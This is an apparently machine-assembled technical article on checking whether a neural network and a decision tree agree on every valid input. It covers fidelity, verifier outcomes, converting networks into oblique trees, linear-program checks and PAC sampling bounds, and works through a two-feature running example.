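# Checking whether a neural network and a decision tree agree on all inputs

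## What the check asks

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers that describe a case and computes a score for each of a fixed set of classes, using layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. It returns the class with the highest score. Even a small network can have hundreds of weights, and nobody can tell how it behaves by reading them. A decision tree also sorts cases into classes, but it uses explicit tests, such as whether a patient is older than 60, and a person can follow these from the top of the tree to the answer. Researchers therefore train trees to copy networks, and use the copies to explain the networks or replace them. Both uses assume that the two models give the same answers. Checking this means finding an input on which they differ or proving that none exists.

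In the most common kind of decision tree, the axis-aligned tree, each test compares one input feature with a threshold. An input passes through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which assigns it a class. Because each test limits only one feature, the inputs that reach a given leaf fill a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. The boxes do not overlap, and together they cover the whole input space. This makes checking easier, because the tree gives the same class everywhere in a box and only the network's answer can change.

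The check also needs a valid domain, which is the set of inputs over which somebody claims that the two models agree. Its description may include a range for each feature, a requirement that some features be whole numbers, and relations between features, such as that years worked cannot exceed age. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) shows why the domain should be restricted, using the example of replacing an image classifier with a smaller, faster network. If the two networks had to give the same label to every possible image, they would have to agree on inputs that are mostly meaningless noise. The book's more practical version requires agreement only on images similar to those in a given finite set. A domain can also be too narrow, because inputs outside it may still turn up in use and the claim does not cover them.

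Write N(x) for the network's answer on input x, T(x) for the tree's answer, and D for the valid domain. A counterexample is an input x in D with N(x) ≠ T(x), and the check asks whether the set of counterexamples

K = { x in D : N(x) ≠ T(x) }

is empty. For two networks f and f′, *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) turns the same question into a formula with three conditions: y = f(x), y′ = f′(x) and y ≠ y′. The formula goes to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. If no values satisfy it, the networks are equal. If some do, the solver typically returns an input that separates them. Putting a tree in the place of f′, and adding the condition that x lies in D, gives the check on a tree.

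That formula does not include the correct class of x, so a tree that reproduces every one of the network's mistakes passes the check. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied networks that predict a number and found simple copies that matched their network closely but in several cases predicted the data worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

### A running example

The following network and tree are a made-up illustration. There are two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and every point of that square is valid. The network has one hidden unit,

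h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5),

where ReLU is the function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The network answers 1 if h is above 0, and otherwise 0. (In terms of scores, class 1 has the score h, class 0 has the constant score 0, and a tie goes to class 0.) So the network answers 1 exactly when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5, which is the corner of the square beyond a sloping line from (0.5, 1) to (1, 0.5). The tree answers 1 if both features are above 0.75. It tests x1 first and then, where needed, x2, which gives three leaves.

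| Leaf | Box | Tree's answer | Area | Area of disagreement |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| A | x1 at most 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.03125 |
| B | x1 above 0.75, x2 at most 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.03125 |
| C | x1 and x2 both above 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0 |

In leaf C the features always sum to more than 1.5, so the network answers 1 as well. But leaf A contains a triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) on which the network answers 1 and the tree answers 0. For example, at the point (0.7, 0.9) in this triangle, h = 0.1 and x1 is below the tree's threshold. Leaf B contains the mirror image, a triangle with corners (1, 0.5), (1, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.75). Each triangle has two sides of length 0.25 that meet at a right angle, so its area is 0.03125, and together the triangles cover 6.25% of the square.

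### Fidelity is a different claim

The usual measure of how well a tree copies a network is fidelity, the share of inputs, under a stated distribution, on which the two give the same answer. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) defines it as one minus the expected disagreement over the distribution of the data. In practice, people estimate it on test inputs that were not used to build the tree. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1990s) reports fidelities from 85.7% to 95.9%, measured this way on four data sets.

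When inputs are spread uniformly over the square, the tree in the running example has a fidelity of 93.75%, even though it misses half of the region where the network outputs 1. That region covers only an eighth of the square, so a tree with no tests that always outputs 0 would still have a fidelity of 87.5%.

Fidelity also depends heavily on the input distribution, even when the two models stay the same. Suppose the two features are always equal in the test data. The network and the tree then both output 1 exactly when x1 is above 0.75, so fidelity is 100%. Now suppose the inputs are spread evenly along the part of the line x1 + x2 = 1.6 that lies in the square. The network outputs 1 on all of them, but the tree does so only when x1 is between 0.75 and 0.85, so fidelity drops to 25%.

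Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured such an effect by fitting a simple logistic model around each of 50 points near a small network's decision boundary and comparing the probabilities that the two models gave. The mean squared difference was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.1094 close to the point that the simple model was supposed to explain. Only 4.3% of the evaluation samples fell that close, so the poor fit there barely affected the average. Because an average can hide a poor fit in this way, it makes sense to report fidelity under more than one distribution. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) does this for copies of random forests (collections of trees that vote), giving one figure for uniform inputs and another for test data, both of which are 1.0 for an exact copy.

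If the set K is empty, fidelity is 100% under every distribution on the valid domain. If K contains even one input, fidelity is zero under the distribution that puts all its weight on that input. A fidelity of 100% under one particular distribution shows only that K has probability zero under it, and a test set only estimates that probability. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (2024) distinguishes exact equivalence from rare disagreement when it compares a network with a random forest in small neighbourhoods of 100 test inputs. It counts a neighbourhood as equivalent only if the models agree at every point in it, and has a separate category for neighbourhoods where they disagree with a probability below 0.1.

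The gap matters when the tree serves as an explanation, because people read the tree to see which features the network uses. On data with x1 = x2, a tree with the single test "x1 above 0.75" also has perfect fidelity, and a reader would conclude that x2 is irrelevant to the network. Over the whole square, that tree's fidelity is 81.25%. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed the same problem with a classifier they built for bail decisions. The classifier used race and gender, but their explanation of it left both out and relied on features such as earlier jail terms. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier after seeing the misleading explanation than after seeing the classifier itself. Such an explanation can match the classifier on the data because the remaining features can stand in for the missing ones. There are often several possible stand-ins, and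 *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that many copies of one model can have similar fidelity but differ in how fair they look.

Agreement on all valid inputs would rule out a tree that deceptively leaves out race when the network uses it, provided that the domain is wide enough. The domain must include two people who differ only in race but get different answers from the network. A tree that never tests race gives both people the same answer, so it must disagree with the network on at least one of them, and that person is a counterexample. A test set may contain no such pair, so it could miss the disagreement.

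When the tree is to replace the network, the question is whether evidence about one model applies to the other. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a tree with 100 leaves to copy a network that chooses among 219 switching actions on a simulated power grid. The tree picked the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, yet it kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 simulated episodes, against the network's 37. Disagreement is therefore not always a defect in a replacement. But the tree's choices depend mainly on how the grid is connected, while the network's depend mainly on how heavily the lines are loaded, so the network's safety record is little evidence of how safe the tree is. Dmitruka and Freivalds also warn that good overall agreement can hide failures in rare cases where safety is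 at risk.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) wanted to use evidence about decision trees to support claims about the neural networks that steer a group of drones. The trees had a fidelity of 97.9% on held-out data, and a model built from them met a safety limit on collisions. Over 200 decisions, the 2.1% disagreement rate amounts to about four departures from the tree per drone, and fidelity alone doesn't show whether those four are harmless. Farooq and Iqbal also ran the original networks in simulation and found that the safety figures differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence about the simulated conditions, but it is a statistical result about the networks, and the formal result still covers only the trees.

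### Three possible outcomes

A check can end in a counterexample, a proof of agreement, or no verdict. A counterexample is a valid input on which the two models disagree, and anybody can confirm it by running both. A proof has to cover every input in the valid domain. The check gives no verdict when the method runs out of time or samples, or when its analysis is too coarse to decide.

The annual competition for programs that verify neural networks scores the same outcomes. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a program earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout, an error or "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong result. If two programs contradict each other, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it, and the organisers run that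 input through the network themselves. Since 2026 they have required the input to meet the stated limits exactly, with no allowance for rounding. With an allowance, one program could correctly prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input from just outside the domain.

The possible outcomes depend on the method. A best-effort search tries inputs, chosen at random or by following gradients, so it may find a counterexample but can't prove that the two models agree. A sound verifier reports agreement only when there is no counterexample. A complete verifier is also sound and, given enough time, always returns either a proof of agreement or a real counterexample.

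| Method | Counterexample | Proof | No verdict |
|--|--|--|--|
| Best-effort search | Yes | Never | Whenever it finds nothing |
| Sound but incomplete verifier | Only with a search added | Yes | When its bounds are too loose |
| Complete verifier | Yes | Yes | When time or memory runs out |

Many programs combine a search for counterexamples with an attempt at proof. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool NNV first ran a fixed number of simulations to look for a counterexample and attempted a proof only if it found none. Another tool, PyRAT, is complete for ReLU networks "given enough time", but it may need more time than is available. Even deciding whether a tree and a tree ensemble agree on all inputs is NP-hard, as Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 (discussed in the survey *Trustworthy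 Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, 2026). No known method is fast on every problem of that kind, so a complete verifier with a time limit will sometimes return no verdict.

In the running example, a search that tried only points with x1 = x2 would never reach a verdict. A single query at (0.7, 0.9) would show that the network and the tree disagree.

### Where the question comes from

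Researchers developed the practice of comparing readable rules with a network in the late 1980s and the 1990s, and called it rule extraction. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) reviews the early methods, which searched through candidate if-then rules and tested each one against the network. Not all of these tests guaranteed that a rule was valid. Saito and Nakano's 1988 method ran the network on two chosen settings of the inputs and accepted the rule if both answers fitted, so it could accept rules that were false on other inputs. Gallant's 1993 method passed whole intervals of values through the network. It accepted only valid rules but missed some of the more general ones, and Thrun's validity interval analysis later reduced that loss. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, grew a tree from the network's answers instead of testing rules one by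 one, and its success was measured by the tree's fidelity to the network.

The check is an equivalence query, a term from learning theory. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies a learner that has to identify an unknown set by asking questions about it. A membership query asks whether a given element belongs to the set. An equivalence query proposes a complete candidate, and the reply is either "yes" or an element on which the candidate is wrong. *Learning with the Aid of an Oracle* (Tamon, 2014) gives the version for functions, in which the reply to a wrong candidate g for the unknown function f is an input a with g(a) ≠ f(a). In the check, f is the network and g is the tree. Running the trained network once answers a membership query, but there is no direct way to get the network's answer to an equivalence query, so somebody has to construct the reply by search or by proof.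 Angluin faced a similar difficulty with human experts, who may be unable to answer equivalence queries correctly, and suggested testing the candidate on random samples instead, which replaces the exact "yes" with a statistical one.

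## When a tree can match a network exactly

It makes sense to ask whether the tree could match the network at all before searching for counterexamples. An axis-aligned tree usually can't if the inputs vary continuously. An oblique tree, which compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold at each test, can match a large family of networks exactly but may need an enormous number of leaves.

### Why an axis-aligned tree falls short

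A network's decision boundary is the set of points where its output changes. In the running example, this is the sloping line x1 + x2 = 1.5. An axis-aligned tree has finitely many leaves, so the edges of its leaf boxes are finitely many horizontal and vertical segments, each of which meets the sloping line at most once. The line has infinitely many points, so some point on it lies strictly inside a leaf box. Near that point, the network outputs 1 above the line and 0 below it, while the tree assigns one class to the whole box. The two models therefore disagree over a region of positive area on one side of the line, however many leaves the tree has.

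Adding leaves does shrink the region. Suppose that the tree's region for class 1 has the outline of a staircase, with its inner corners evenly spaced along the line. The tree in the running example has one such corner, at (0.75, 0.75). With k corners, k + 1 right-angled triangles remain between the staircase and the line, and the two short sides of each triangle have length 0.5/(k + 1). Each triangle has an area of 0.125/(k + 1)², so together they cover

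0.125/(k + 1)

of the square. A tree of this shape needs k thresholds on x1 and one threshold on x2 for each step, which makes 2k + 1 leaves.

| Inner corners | Leaves | Share of the square in disagreement |
|--|--|--|
| 1 | 3 | 6.25% |
| 4 | 9 | 2.5% |
| 24 | 49 | 0.5% |
| 124 | 249 | 0.1% |

Steps that straddle the line leave less disagreement. With the best spacing, k corners leave 0.125/(2k + 1), so 62 corners are enough for 0.1%, but no finite number eliminates the disagreement. The tree needs more boxes when the sloping boundary depends on more features. With d features, steps of side s require on the order of (1/s)^(d−1) boxes along the boundary, and the disagreement still shrinks only in proportion to s.

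An axis-aligned tree can match a network exactly if the network's boundary runs parallel to the axes, as it can with the single hidden unit ReLU(x1 − 0.75). A tree can also match a network when the inputs are discrete and finite in number, because it can separate every point from the others. But training rarely sets a weight to exactly zero, so on continuous inputs the boundary will usually slope, and there will be inputs where the tree and network disagree.

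### Copying a tree with a network

It is easier for a network to match a tree's answers than for a tree to match a network's. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units, ReLU(0.75 − x1) and ReLU(0.75 − x2), and answers 1 when both units are zero. It agrees with the tree in the running example everywhere except at some inputs where a feature equals exactly 0.75.

Copying a tree's scores is harder. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, studies whether networks with a single hidden layer of unlimited width can represent a function that equals 1 inside a union of boxes and 0 outside. A two-class tree has this form if we treat its answer as a score. Kumar measures a function's complexity by its Radon total variation, which corresponds to the smallest total weight such a network needs to produce it. With one feature, this is roughly the total change in the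 function's slope. A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance w has slope 1/w, so its slope changes by 2/w in total, which grows without limit as the ramp steepens into a jump.

Kumar proves that the measure is infinite for a tree with hard thresholds, whatever the number of features. A network with one hidden layer and a bounded total weight therefore can't approximate the tree's score to arbitrary accuracy, and getting closer takes more layers or ever larger weights. Smoothing the tree doesn't always make the measure finite. With more than one feature, it generally stays infinite if ramps replace the jumps, and it also stays infinite for S-shaped curves once the tree combines two or more tests. Blurring the whole function with a Gaussian does make the measure finite, but Kumar's upper bound on it grows exponentially with the number of features.

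The result changes if only the answers have to match, not the scores. Kumar constructs a smooth score that equals 1 throughout a box and is below 1 everywhere outside it. The score has finite Radon total variation, and thresholding it at 1 recovers the box exactly. The gap in the paper's title therefore concerns scores and doesn't prevent a shallow network and a tree from giving the same answers.

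### Turning a network into an oblique tree

An oblique tree can represent a sloping boundary exactly. The network in the running example matches the tree with the single test "x1 + x2 above 1.5". An oblique tree can also match any network built from weighted sums and ReLU units. A ReLU unit is off when it outputs 0 and on when it passes its weighted sum through unchanged. For any fixed on-off pattern of the units, every score is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant.

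The conversion goes through the units in order. Whether a first-layer unit is on depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, which an oblique test can check. On each branch, the tests so far have determined which earlier units are on, so the input to a unit in the next layer is again a weighted sum of the original features, and another oblique test can check it. After the last unit, further tests compare the class scores, and each leaf gets the class with the highest score.

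Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, write this as a product of matrices. Let W₀, W₁ and so on be the weights of the successive layers, with the constants folded in, and let Aᵢ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer i that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The effective weights are then

D₀ = W₀ and Dᵢ = Wᵢ Aᵢ Dᵢ₋₁,

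and each row of Dᵢ contains the coefficients of one test on the original inputs.

A network with two hidden units is small enough to convert by hand. Keep the unit from the running example and add a second one:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5), h2 = ReLU(x1 − 0.75).

Suppose class 1 has the score h1 − 2·h2 and class 0 always has the score 0, with ties going to class 0 as before. Each of h1 and h2 can be on or off, which gives four patterns.

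| x1 + x2 above 1.5? | x1 above 0.75? | Score of class 1 | Answer |
|--|--|--|--|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 − 2·x1, always negative here | 0 |
| Yes | No | x1 + x2 − 1.5, always positive here | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | x2 − x1 | 1 if x2 is above x1, otherwise 0 |

A complete tree would test both units and then the sign of the score, which gives eight leaves. Three of them are unreachable because the sign of the score is already settled in the first three rows. The first two rows give the same answer, so they can share a leaf, which reduces the total to four. The resulting tree answers 0 if x1 + x2 is at most 1.5. Otherwise, it answers 1 if x1 is at most 0.75. If x1 is above 0.75, it answers 1 when x2 is above x1 and 0 when it is not. This tree and the network agree at every point on the square.

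Several researchers have developed versions of this conversion. Lee and Jaakkola's locally constant networks are intermediate between networks and oblique trees. Monke and colleagues describe Aytekin's 2022 paper as covering convolutional and recurrent networks as well as plain ones, and they add proofs that include the constant terms and other activation functions made of straight pieces. If the hidden units use a smooth curve such as tanh, straight pieces can only approximate it, so the conversion is no longer exact.

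### How large the tree becomes

Each additional ReLU unit can double the number of branches. A network with 12 hidden units has 4,096 on-off patterns, and one with 96 has about 8 × 10²⁸. Most of these patterns are usually impossible, though, because the units' boundaries cut the input space into far fewer pieces. With two input features, the boundaries of 32 first-layer units are lines that divide the plane into at most 529 regions, although there are more than four billion patterns. This maximum rises steeply with the number of features, reaching 41,449 with four.

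*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to avoid building branches that no input can reach. The algorithm converts networks that choose actions into "soft decision trees". Each test passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped function and compares the result with 0.5, which is the same as comparing the sum with zero, so these trees are oblique trees. At each node, the algorithm considers only the inputs that can reach it. It adds a test for a hidden unit only if some of these inputs switch the unit on and others switch it off. When no such unit remains, it compares output scores in the same way, and it makes a leaf once a single action scores highest for all inputs that reach the node. Each of these checks is a linear program, a problem of finding a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities,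 which standard solvers solve quickly.

Chang and colleagues prove that the tree matches the network on all inputs, provided that both break ties the same way. They also show that the tree's size grows polynomially with the width of the hidden layers if the numbers of inputs, outputs and layers stay fixed. The exponent includes the number of inputs times the number of layers, so the guarantee is of little use for a network with hundreds of features. Their test problems were small. Driving a car up a hill has two inputs, and balancing a pole on a cart has four. Every conversion took less than 60 seconds, and the trees grew faster for the pole problem.

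Schlüter (2025) tested more kinds of network in *Towards Formal Explainability*, converting 3,000 small networks trained on six data sets into trees and removing impossible branches after each layer. Every architecture produced such branches, more often in deeper layers. Removing them early keeps the tree smaller, because an impossible branch at the tenth of 30 levels could otherwise grow into a subtree with about a million nodes. Schlüter also roughly halves the number of linear programs by reusing their solutions. When a program shows that a node is reachable, it returns an input that reaches it. That input must continue into one of the node's two branches, so only the other branch needs a new program.

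Monke and colleagues shrink the tree much further with their algorithm RENTT, which builds a branch only if at least one training input follows it.

| Task | Hidden units | Nodes in the RENTT tree |
|--|--|--|
| Absolute value of one number | 8 + 4 | 39 |
| Wine quality | 8 + 4 | 68 |
| Iris species | 8 + 4 | 114 |
| Car evaluation | 8 + 4 | 398 |
| Forest cover type | 64 + 32 | 7,638,684 |

RENTT's running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power 1.3 to 1.5. For an earlier exact method, by Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, the fitted power was about 19. Monke and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that RENTT would need 3 to 30 minutes and up to 630 gigabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 hidden units, but they did not run one of that size.

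The method gains this speed by leaving the tree incomplete. The tree reproduces the network on every input whose on-off pattern occurred in the training data, but it has no branch for other patterns until somebody adds one. The matching accuracies that Monke and colleagues report for networks and trees therefore don't show that the two agree on every valid input. The result isn't easy to read either. The forest cover tree has about 13 nodes for every example in the data set, and each of its tests can involve all 54 features.

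### From conversion to a check

Even an unreadable conversion is useful for checking a smaller, readable tree. The converted network is a list of regions, each described by linear inequalities and with known formulas for the scores. The readable tree is a list of leaf boxes. A counterexample must lie in one of the regions and one of the boxes, so it is enough to examine every pair. If the leaf's class is t, one looks for a valid input in both the region and the box at which some other class has a higher score than t. As long as linear inequalities also describe the valid domain, this is again a linear program for each rival class. A solution is a counterexample, and if no program has a solution, the network and the tree agree everywhere in the domain. (Ties need the same treatment as in the network.)

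In the running example, the network has two regions and the tree has three leaves, which makes six pairs. The answers already match in three of them, and the other three need a linear program.

- In leaf A the tree answers 0, so the program maximises x1 + x2 − 1.5 over the box. The maximum is 0.25, at (0.75, 1), which is a counterexample.
- In leaf B the maximum is also 0.25, at (1, 0.75), which is another counterexample.
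- In leaf C the tree answers 1, so the program looks for a point with x1 + x2 at most 1.5 and both features above 0.75. There is none.

Linear programming solvers usually treat "above" as "at least", so for leaf C they would return the point (0.75, 0.75), which belongs to leaf A, where both models output 0. Requiring both features to be at least 0.75 + t and maximizing t avoids this mistake. The maximum here is zero, so no input in leaf C is a counterexample. Running both models on every point the solver returns also catches the mistake.

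*Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) carries out this kind of comparison algebraically. It converts a network into a typed affine decision structure, which is an oblique tree with a linear formula at each leaf and with identical parts merged. Subtracting one structure from another gives a third, which is zero everywhere exactly when the two networks are equal. Otherwise, it shows where they differ and by how much. The paper's examples compare two networks, but an axis-aligned tree fits the same format, with a constant at each leaf. The comparison takes time quadratic in the number of regions, which can be exponential in the size of the network.

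Chang and colleagues converted their controllers to verify that a controller brings the car or the pole to a required state from every starting point in a given range. Using the tree instead of the network made verification up to 21 times faster for the car and up to twice as fast for the pole, partly because a formula for the network needs an extra variable for each hidden unit, while a formula for the tree needs only the inputs and the chosen action. These figures don't measure how long it takes to check agreement, but they suggest that a solver can handle the tree more easily than the network if the tree stays small.

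### Comparing two trees is much easier

If both models are axis-aligned trees, neither needs converting. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, compare each path of one tree with each path of the other that ends in a different class. Two paths share an input exactly when the values they allow overlap for every feature. If any such pair shares an input, the trees differ; otherwise they agree on all inputs. The running time is polynomial, at most proportional to the product of the two tree sizes multiplied by the smaller size.

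The tree in the running example assigns the same class to every input as a second tree that tests the same two conditions in the opposite order. Four pairs of paths end in different classes, but no input can follow both paths in a pair, because one requires some feature to be above 0.75 and the other requires it to be at most 0.75.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev timed their method, written in Python on a laptop, on trees that differed in the class of a single leaf. It took 3.7 seconds for trees with 1,203 nodes and 469 seconds for trees with 6,003. An earlier approach rewrites each tree as a shortest possible logical formula before comparing them. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev designed trees to be hard for that approach. On these trees, it needed 2,789 seconds at 39 nodes and had not finished after 150,000 seconds at 45 nodes.

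Comparing two oblique trees one pair of leaves at a time also takes time polynomial in their sizes, with a linear program replacing the overlap test. A network is harder to compare this way because the equivalent tree can be very large.

### Weaker claims when equality fails

Since an axis-aligned tree will rarely equal a network on continuous inputs, a proof usually has to aim at something weaker. One option is to require the scores to be close, so that they differ by no more than a tolerance ε anywhere in the domain. For two scores a and b, Schlüter and colleagues use the expression

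ReLU(a − b − ε) + ReLU(b − a − ε),

which is zero exactly when a and b are within ε of each other. The check costs about as much as the one for equality. They applied it to two networks trained on the same simple task, a continuous version of "exactly one of the two inputs is 1". The networks differed by more than 0.3 only in eight regions near the centre of the square, far from the corners where the task fixes the answer.

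An axis-aligned tree that stores a score at each leaf can always approximate a ReLU network's scores to within any chosen tolerance, even when it can't match them exactly. The network's scores change gradually, so the error stays below the tolerance if the tree's boxes are small enough. In the running example, boxes with sides of 0.01 are enough for a tolerance of 0.01. But close scores can still give different answers near the decision boundary. If every class score is within ε of the network's, the answers are guaranteed to match only where the network's margin is above 2ε.

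That suggests another claim, that the tree agrees with the network wherever the network's confidence is high. Some verifiers can prove this directly, and the tree needs no scores of its own. In the running example, the margin of class 1 is h, and its largest value among the counterexamples is 0.25, at the two points that the linear programs found. The tree therefore agrees with the network wherever the margin exceeds 0.25. With k inner corners on the line, this limit drops to 0.5/(k + 1), or 0.004 for the tree with 249 leaves. With the limit at 0.25, the claim covers only 3.125% of the square, a quarter of the region where the network answers 1. It covers none of the inputs where the network answers 0, because the network gives both classes a score of 0 there.

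A third possibility is to claim full agreement on a stated part of the domain. In the running example, all counterexamples lie in two boxes, where one feature is above 0.75 and the other is above 0.5 but at most 0.75. These boxes cover 12.5% of the square. A system could safely use the tree everywhere else and run the network only for inputs in the boxes. Across the whole square, the network answers 1 whenever the tree does, which may be enough agreement for someone who acts only on the answer 1.

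Restricting the domain can also make the conversion practical. Schlüter's software can fix some features, or limit the inputs to a chosen region, before it builds the tree, so it never creates branches outside that region. A RENTT tree likewise matches its network exactly on inputs whose on-off patterns appeared in the training data. Such a guarantee is useful only if one can tell whether it covers a new input. For RENTT, this means running the input through the network's units and looking for a matching branch.

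## Random sampling and the guarantee it gives

The simplest way to look for a counterexample is to draw valid inputs at random, run the network and the tree on each, and compare the answers. This requires only the network's answers, so it works for any architecture, even if the owner keeps the weights secret. If no disagreement turns up, the draws still support the weaker claim that the two models disagree on at most a small share of inputs drawn the same way.

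### How many draws are enough

Suppose that somebody fixes the tree before drawing any inputs, and let p be the probability that the two models disagree on a random input. A single draw misses the disagreement with probability 1 − p, so m independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^m. Let ε now be the largest share of disagreement that one is willing to accept. If p is above ε, the chance that all m draws agree is below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). This is no more than a chosen risk δ if

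m ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

When that many draws show no disagreement, we can say with confidence 1 − δ that the network and the tree disagree on at most a fraction ε of the inputs. Learning theorists call this guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC, because it allows both a small error ε and a small risk δ. The confidence describes the procedure, in that a tree that disagrees on more than a fraction ε of the inputs would pass with probability at most δ. It does not mean that a tree that has passed has a probability of 1 − δ of meeting the bound.

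| Accepted disagreement | Draws for 95% confidence | Draws for 99.9999% confidence |
|--|--|--|
| 1% | 300 | 1,382 |
| 0.1% | 2,996 | 13,816 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 13.8 million |

Higher confidence takes few extra draws, because the number of draws depends only on the logarithm of the risk. A tenfold smaller ε takes ten times as many draws. The formula doesn't include the number of features, so 300 draws give the same guarantee for two features as for two thousand.

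In the running example, the models disagree on 6.25% of the square, and the probability that 50 uniform draws all miss this region is 0.9375^50, or about 4%. The tree with 249 leaves disagrees with the network on only 0.1% of the square, so 300 draws would find no disagreement 74% of the time. That result would be consistent with the guarantee, because 300 draws without a disagreement support only the claim that the models disagree on at most 1% of the square.

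The draws have to be independent. Three hundred readings from one patient on one afternoon don't count as 300 draws from the population of patients.

A test can also accept a tree that disagrees with the network on a few sampled inputs. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) describes such a test for comparing a network with an automaton, a simple machine that reads a sequence step by step. Given a required fidelity and a slack γ, the test draws ln(1/δ)/(2γ²) inputs and accepts the automaton if its fidelity on the sample reaches the required level. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from the true average, the true fidelity is then at most γ below that level, with confidence 1 − δ. For a slack of 1% and 95% confidence, this takes 14,979 draws. The number is the same even when disagreement is rare,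 a case in which exact binomial probabilities require far fewer draws. To show at the same confidence that disagreement is at most 1%, 473 draws are enough if the test allows one disagreement, and 628 if it allows two.

### Checking one tree after another

People often correct a tree after finding a counterexample and then test the new version, and each test is another chance for a bad tree to pass. If 20 successive versions each disagree with the network on slightly more than 1% of inputs, and each has a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

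da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, correct for this by making each test stricter than the one before. They extract grammars from networks that accept or reject sequences, and at the i-th check they draw

(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

inputs. The risk at the i-th check is then δ/2^i, and these risks add up to less than δ however long the process runs. With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, the first check takes 369 draws, the tenth 993 and the twentieth 1,686. Every check needs fresh draws.

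Inputs chosen by a learning algorithm can't replace these random draws. da Silva and Yovine also recorded the network's outputs on badly formed sequences that their algorithm queried along the way. Any such sequence the network accepts is hard evidence that no grammar of the intended kind can match it. But if the network accepts none of them, we can't infer how often it would accept badly formed sequences, because the algorithm's progress determined which ones it queried. The same limit applies to the queries used to build a decision tree.

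### When the tree was fitted to the sample

The formula for one fixed tree does not hold if the same sample is used both to build the tree and to check it. A large enough tree can put each of 300 sample points in its own leaf and agree with the network on all of them, even if it disagrees with the network elsewhere.

Smaller trees have the same problem to a lesser degree. Take 1,000 candidate trees that each disagree with the network on exactly 1% of inputs. Each one has a 4.9% chance of agreeing on all 300 draws, so about 49 of them will do so on average, and an algorithm that looks for a good fit will pick one of those. The guarantee therefore has to cover every tree that the algorithm could have picked. The union bound does this by adding up the risks for all the candidates. If H is the set of candidates and |H| is their number, the requirement becomes

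m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε,

which is 991 draws for 1,000 candidates at 1% and 95% confidence. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses a bound of this type to choose among small trees that explain a black-box model. It computes one sample size for the whole class of trees, and then measures each tree's agreement on a sample of that size.

This version of the bound requires a finite number of candidates, so it covers thresholds on a grid but not thresholds that can take any real value. For example, 9,801 trees have the same shape as the one in the running example and thresholds at multiples of 0.01, and covering them all requires 1,219 draws. It is usually simpler to finish the tree first and then test it on 300 new inputs, which are easy to label by running the network.

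### TREPAC

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, use the same sample to build a tree and derive its guarantee. Their algorithm, TREPAC, takes a sample size m, a maximum number of tests n, and a maximum number k of disagreements between the tree and the network on the sample. The network labels m random inputs. Starting from a single node, the algorithm repeatedly adds the test that best separates the two classes by entropy, a measure of how mixed the classes are. It queues a new branch for further splitting if the branch misclassifies more than k/(n + 1) examples. A tree with n tests has n + 1 leaves, so once every leaf is within this limit, the whole tree has at most k disagreements. If the algorithm uses up its n tests before then, the tree may have more than k disagreements, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

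The sample size for a given k follows from the binomial distribution. If a tree disagrees with the network on a share ε of inputs, the chance that at most k of m draws show a disagreement is

B = Σ C(m, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^(m−j), for j from 0 to k,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j draws out of m. Trees with more disagreement have an even smaller chance. The guarantee therefore holds for all candidates if |H| · B is at most δ, and a few lines of code find the smallest m that satisfies this.

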